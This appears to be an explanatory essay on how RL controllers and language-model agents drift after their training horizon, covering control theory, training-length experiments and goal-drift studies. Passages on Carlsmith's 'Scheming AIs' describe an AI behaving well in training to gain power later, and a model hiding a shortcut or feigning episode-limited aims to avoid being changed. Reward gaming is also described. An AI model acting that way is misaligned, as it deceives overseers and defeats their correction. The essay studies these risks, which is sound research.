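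Longer tests give only limited reassurance. Suppose 8,000 runs all stay in the goal set for 7,000 steps. If the chance of leaving is the same at every step, it is probably below about 1 in 19 million per step. At the peg's 500 steps per second, that still allows a 9 percent chance of leaving within an hour. When the system drifts, the chance isn't constant but rises as the system nears the edge of the set.

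### When these conditions are the wrong ones

Conditions that guarantee stability usually exclude some stable policies. The peg's sideways motion is stable with a p between −1 and 0, but the required signs rule out those values. They also prevent a network from pushing less at a large error than at a moderate one, though doing so may be useful when a robot has to approach a distant target gently. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method may sacrifice some optimality, although the constrained policy had the better return in the peg task.

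Stability can also worsen performance when the task really ends at step N. In the example system with three-step episodes, a stable gain of 1.5 gives a cost function value 59 percent higher than the best policy does, with no benefit in return.

If the model is wrong, the constraint can work against its purpose. If the designer has the sign of R wrong, the constraint also gives the response to the accumulated error the wrong sign, and the peg's equation for r then always has a positive solution. Such reversals do occur, for example when a driver backing up with a trailer has to turn the wheel the opposite way from usual. The coordinate change also limits how often the controller can act, because it requires matrix calculations at every step.

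For walking and other repeated movements, coming to rest is a failure. You et al. say their network is poorly suited to locomotion, and suggest optimising the policy directly or choosing the initial weights more carefully. A contracting loop can't walk either unless a clock or another outside signal sets the rhythm. Contraction would make two copies of the robot that start half a stride apart converge until they moved identically, but in a steady walk without a clock they stay half a stride apart.

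## AI agents trained in episodes and run for longer

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train AI agents built on language models. A coding agent, for example, may get a limited number of commands to fix a bug, after which the training program scores the result. In use, the same agent may work for much longer. The research on controllers might seem to support three different claims about such agents:

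- Training puts no direct pressure on what the agent does after the point where an episode would have ended.
- Training rewards the agent for leaving its goal.
- The agent acquires aims that end with the episode.

When a controller drifts after its training horizon, the drift is evidence only that training put no pressure on its behavior after that point. The peg policy's return covered 8 seconds, and a small share of runs had large errors after 16 seconds. A departure that starts after step N can't raise the return, so it doesn't show that training rewarded leaving the goal. By contrast, the Hopper policy earned extra reward by throwing the robot forward before the time limit. Drift also isn't evidence that a policy has an aim, because the peg policy is a fixed rule whose resting point, eigenvalues and memory are enough to explain where the peg goes.

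### Consequences outside the training window

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. He uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period whose consequences directly affect training. If training runs from January to July, this period can't be longer than six months, because no update to the model can depend on later events. It can also be much shorter.

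Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. One model acts to maximize the coins it collects in those ten minutes, and another to maximize the coins it collects over all time. If both collect the same number in ten minutes, they get the same reward. The gradients that update their weights don't depend on what either model does after the ten minutes, so any tendency to optimize for later consequences must arise indirectly.

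Carlsmith describes several ways this could happen. The unlimited goal may be simpler, and training may favour simple goals. A simpler goal might also leave the model more capacity for collecting coins, and so earn it more reward even within the ten minutes. Or the overseers might reward actions that look good for a company's long-term profit, and the model might come to pursue that profit. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about the next trillion.

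Training puts no direct pressure on what happens after step N, so a controller may leave its goal after that step, and an agent's aims may extend past it.

The episode a designer defines may also differ from the period that affects training. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent chooses each day between 1 unit of reward for itself and 10 for the next day's agent. Over 100 days, always taking the 1 earns 100, while always giving earns 990. If each day is a separate episode, a basic policy-gradient method learns to take the 1. But Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes learned to give almost 90 percent of the time, although it ignored reward from later days. This is possibly because an agent that tends to repeat its choices gets high rewards during runs of giving and low rewards during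 runs of taking, and credits the 10 to that day's choice instead of the previous day's.

### Reward now or reward later

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that pursued reward for its own sake would seek it only in the current episode or also in later ones.

The best argument that training favors models that pursue reward only within the current episode comes from setups in which episodes affect one another. Suppose a model does a task in one episode and, in a separate episode, gets reward for honestly reporting any shortcuts it took. A model that pursues reward across episodes may hide a useful shortcut so that the developer doesn't remove it. It then loses reward for the dishonest report, so training pushes against its pursuit of later reward. Tampering with future episodes also takes effort that could have earned reward in the current one. And a small change to the weights might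 turn one kind of model into the other, because both pursue reward and differ only in the period over which they pursue it.

A language model may acquire aims that extend beyond the current episode before reinforcement learning begins. Its training text often treats an AI model as a single entity with a name, so the model may count reward in other conversations as its own. If episodes don't affect one another, acting on this wider aim may never lower the model's reward, in which case training wouldn't select against it. A capable model could also realise that training would change it if it acted on the wider aim, and behave for now as if it cared only about the current episode. To do so, it would have to understand its training and carry out the plan consistently. Without such a plan, whether the wider aim survives training depends largely on how much episodes affect one another, which developers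 can check.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner rejects the assumption behind this debate, arguing that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the agent wants. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to recognise trash, pick it up and take it to the bin, but doesn't automatically create thoughts about reward. Selecting agents that get a lot of reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward.

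If Turner is right, an agent trained to put trash away has no particular reason to stop when the episode ends, because that aim has no time limit. But it might still stop or do something else, since its learned behavior may depend on conditions that held only during training.

The strongest objection to Turner's argument is that reward may be the only thing many different training tasks have in common. A model that already knows what a grader is could do well on all of them by working out what the grader checks. Turner accepts that training on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, could strengthen a model's thinking about reward. He limits his argument to methods like PPO that adjust the policy directly without a model of the environment, and says he had not yet analysed how starting from a language model affects his argument. One sceptical commenter agrees that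 learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but doubts the departures from reward-seeking that Turner describes.

Drift experiments can't settle this debate, because an agent with any of these aims might fail in a long run. A better test would give the agent a choice between reward in the current episode and more reward in a later one, as in the example with the 1 and the 10. A test of Turner's view would have to make the agent choose between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task.

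### Training on the first part of a task

Researchers can measure the effect of training length more easily than an agent's aims. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained four versions of the language model Qwen3-8B as coding agents. The models learned to work in a computer's command line by copying 59,407 recordings of a stronger model, which the researchers cut off at a different length for each version. They then tested the versions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with eight attempts at every task.

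| Cut-off (tokens) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 78 | 24 | 2 | 10 |
| 8,192 | 97 | 25 | 5 | 22 |
| 12,288 | 111 | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 110 | 26 | 4 | 51 |

They explain the levelling-off with a trade-off between two sources of error. Let L_H(π) be a policy's average error in copying the first H actions of a recording, and L_T(π) its average error over all T actions. Many policies may copy the first H actions equally well but behave differently later. The temporal supervision bias is

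B(H) = (the highest L_T among the policies with the lowest L_H) − (the lowest L_T of any policy).

The bias B(H) is how much worse than the best policy a learner could do over the whole task, even after learning the first H actions as well as possible. Suppose a task has 40 actions, each wrong action counts as an error of 1, and some policy can copy the whole task perfectly. If another policy copies the first ten actions and gets the other 30 wrong, B(10) is 30/40, or 0.75. The bias is zero if every policy that gets the first ten actions right also gets the rest right.

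The other source of error is that the learner has only a limited number of recordings, N. Let π_H be the policy it learns from the first H actions and π* the best policy for the whole task. Dang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_T(π_H) − L_T(π*) ≤ B(H) + √2 ΓM √((C(H) + log(2/δ))/N).

M is the largest possible error on one action. C(H) is the logarithm of the number of policies that differ somewhere in the first H actions, so it never decreases as H increases. Γ limits how much a small error in copying the first part can increase the error over the whole task. Halving the second term takes four times as many recordings.

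The theorem doesn't prove that a medium length is best. Dang and colleagues assume that B(H) never rises with H, and Γ can be very large if a policy's early behaviour reveals little about its later behaviour. The theorem also covers only copying errors in situations that the stronger model encountered. It doesn't predict whether the agent completes a task on its own.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer cut-off also gave the model more text to learn from. Dang and colleagues estimated the variation by testing the same trained models repeatedly, so their estimate doesn't include how much the results would change with retraining. They found that training first on 8,192 tokens and then on selected recordings up to 16,384 raised successful attempts from 110 to 126. But the same two-stage training without selection gave 123, so the staging and extra training seem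 to account for most of the gain.

The versions failed in different ways. On a task to repair a web scraper, the version with the shortest training never recovered after encountering the bug, and sometimes it judged the faulty output acceptable. This may be because a short cut-off removes the endings of long recordings, so the training data shows only how short tasks end and the model learns to finish early.

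In its failed attempts at the same task, the version with the longest training often produced a working program, noticed a small formatting problem and then either kept making corrections or broke the program. This resembles a controller that reaches its goal and then leaves it, but short training doesn't seem to be the cause. The version trained on 8,192 tokens succeeded in all eight attempts, while the versions trained on 12,288 and 16,384 tokens succeeded in three and five, so longer training didn't teach the agent when to stop, at least on this task.

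### Why short windows can miss a long-run failure

The basic argument about the return concerned unscored steps. *LongForcing*, the paper on video generation, proves that a problem can remain even when training covers every step in some short window. For any window length shorter than the whole run, two processes can match in every window of that length and still have no complete run in common.

The paper's example uses sequences of three digits. One process produces 000, 011, 101 and 110 equally often, and the other produces 001, 010, 100 and 111 equally often. In both, any two neighbouring digits are equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. The processes differ only in whether the number of ones is even or odd, and you need all three digits to tell. Similarly, a grader who reads an agent's log in short, separate pieces may not notice that the agent paid the same invoice twice, a hundred steps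 apart.

The result applies to training that compares short windows in isolation. If a model learned the correct probability of each step given everything before it, its probabilities for complete runs would also be correct.

As a model generates a long video, small errors build up and the picture deteriorates. In the video experiments, lengthening the training videos from about 5 to 20 seconds cut the average drift score at 59 seconds from 67.5 to 31.9. Training on longer videos therefore reduced drift well beyond the training length, but didn't eliminate it.

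But the improvement wasn't steady. The overall quality score for 30-second videos was 81.9 after training on 5-second videos, 78.0 on 10-second, 79.2 on 15-second and 82.8 on 20-second videos. A different teacher model also evaluated the videos at each training length, so differences between the teachers may explain part of the result.

### Language-model agents in long runs

Tests of language-model agents show that they can lose track of a goal, but most don't connect this to the length of training. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions, then exposed them to competing goals over more than 100,000 tokens. It measured drift against each agent's behaviour in a neutral baseline. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and faced pressure to abandon the goal. The paper links this to a growing tendency to repeat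 patterns from the preceding text. It didn't vary the agents' training, so the role of training length remains open.

Newer agents do better on a similar test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and recent ones held to that goal well even under pressure. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift instead of correcting it. What is in their memory can therefore make these agents fail without a long run of their own, much as unfamiliar internal states can make recurrent models fail. This experiment also doesn't test whether training on longer episodes would help.

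An agent can also pursue part of a task for too long. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal replacing the overall goal. In one of its examples, several agents work on a question together, and the one that checks answers keeps rejecting them. Each rejection may seem reasonable by itself, but together they can turn a successful attempt into a failure. This kind of drift could happen early in a run, so it need not be related to the training horizon.

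*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) varied the training length by giving web-browsing agents different limits on the number of interactions. It compared how well the agents learned and performed, but did not test whether they later abandoned a goal. With a limit of 20, learning was slower and noisier. Agents with long limits did better on a complex website that required exploration, but the limit made little difference on a simpler one.

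In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write notes between games for another model that never changed. Training runs normally consisted of three games, and each set of notes got credit only for the result of the next game. The test used rock-paper-scissors matches of six rounds and ran for five games, two more than a normal training run. The playing model won an average of 3.28 more rounds than it lost, compared with 0.21 when the notes came from the note-writing model before its training. But the task was to keep improving against an opponent, so the result doesn't show whether an agent would hold a fixed goal.

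A homeostasis test, in which an agent has to keep a quantity such as warehouse stock within a range, would be more like the peg task. As in the test proposed for the peg, researchers could train copies of the agent on episodes of different lengths, run them all for much longer, and restart some runs with the same stock but an empty memory.

### A substitute for equilibrium

A language-model agent usually has no equilibrium in the control-theory sense. Its context, the text it receives as input, normally changes at every step, so its full state changes even if it does its job perfectly. Files, websites and users' requests change too, and a task such as maintaining a program can have many acceptable states.

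*Drift No More?* (2025) looks for an equilibrium in the agent's behaviour instead. It measures how far a model's responses diverge from those of a reference policy that keeps to the goal, and finds that this divergence tends to level off. Reminders of the goal lower the level. Suppose, for example, that every turn adds 0.02 to the divergence and the model corrects 10 percent of the existing divergence. It then settles at 0.2, or at 0.1 if reminders raise the correction to 20 percent. A steady level may still be unacceptable, as with a peg that rests in the wrong place. The measure also requires a reference policy that behaves correctly throughout a long task.

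Another substitute is to divide the agent's possible states into acceptable and degraded ones. *LongForcing* does this for video models. Suppose a system checked at regular intervals moves from an acceptable to a degraded state with a probability of at most A, and returns with a probability of at least η. Under further conditions, the long-run share of checks that find it in a degraded state is at most

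A/(A + η).

If A is 1 percent and η is 9 percent, that share is at most 10 percent. If η is 0.1 percent, the limit rises to 91 percent. Recovery therefore matters as much as avoiding mistakes, and a test that always starts with a fresh agent provides little information about recovery.

For a language-model agent, the state would have to include its context and any other memory, and the limits on A and η would have to hold throughout the run. They may not hold if the agent becomes more likely to repeat patterns as its context grows. A tester should therefore estimate both probabilities early and late in long runs, and start some runs from contexts in which an agent has already gone wrong.
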